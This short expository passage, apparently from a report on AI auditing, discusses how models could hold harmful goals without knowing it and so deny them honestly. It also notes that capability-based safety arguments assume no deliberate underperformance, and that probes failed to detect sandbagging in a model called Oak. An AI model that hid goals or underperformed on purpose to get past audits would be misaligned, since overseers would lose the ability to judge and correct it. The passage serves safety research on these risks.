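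Even a perfect lie detector would miss some problems. Cooney and colleagues think it is probably possible to train a model that has a harmful goal but isn't aware of it. Such a model could honestly deny having the goal. Auditors can avoid questions about goals by arguing that a model isn't capable of serious harm, which was METR's main reason for calling the risk from Anthropic's models low. But that argument assumes the model isn't underperforming on purpose in capability tests, and the probes that exposed Cedar failed to detect deliberate underperformance in Oak.
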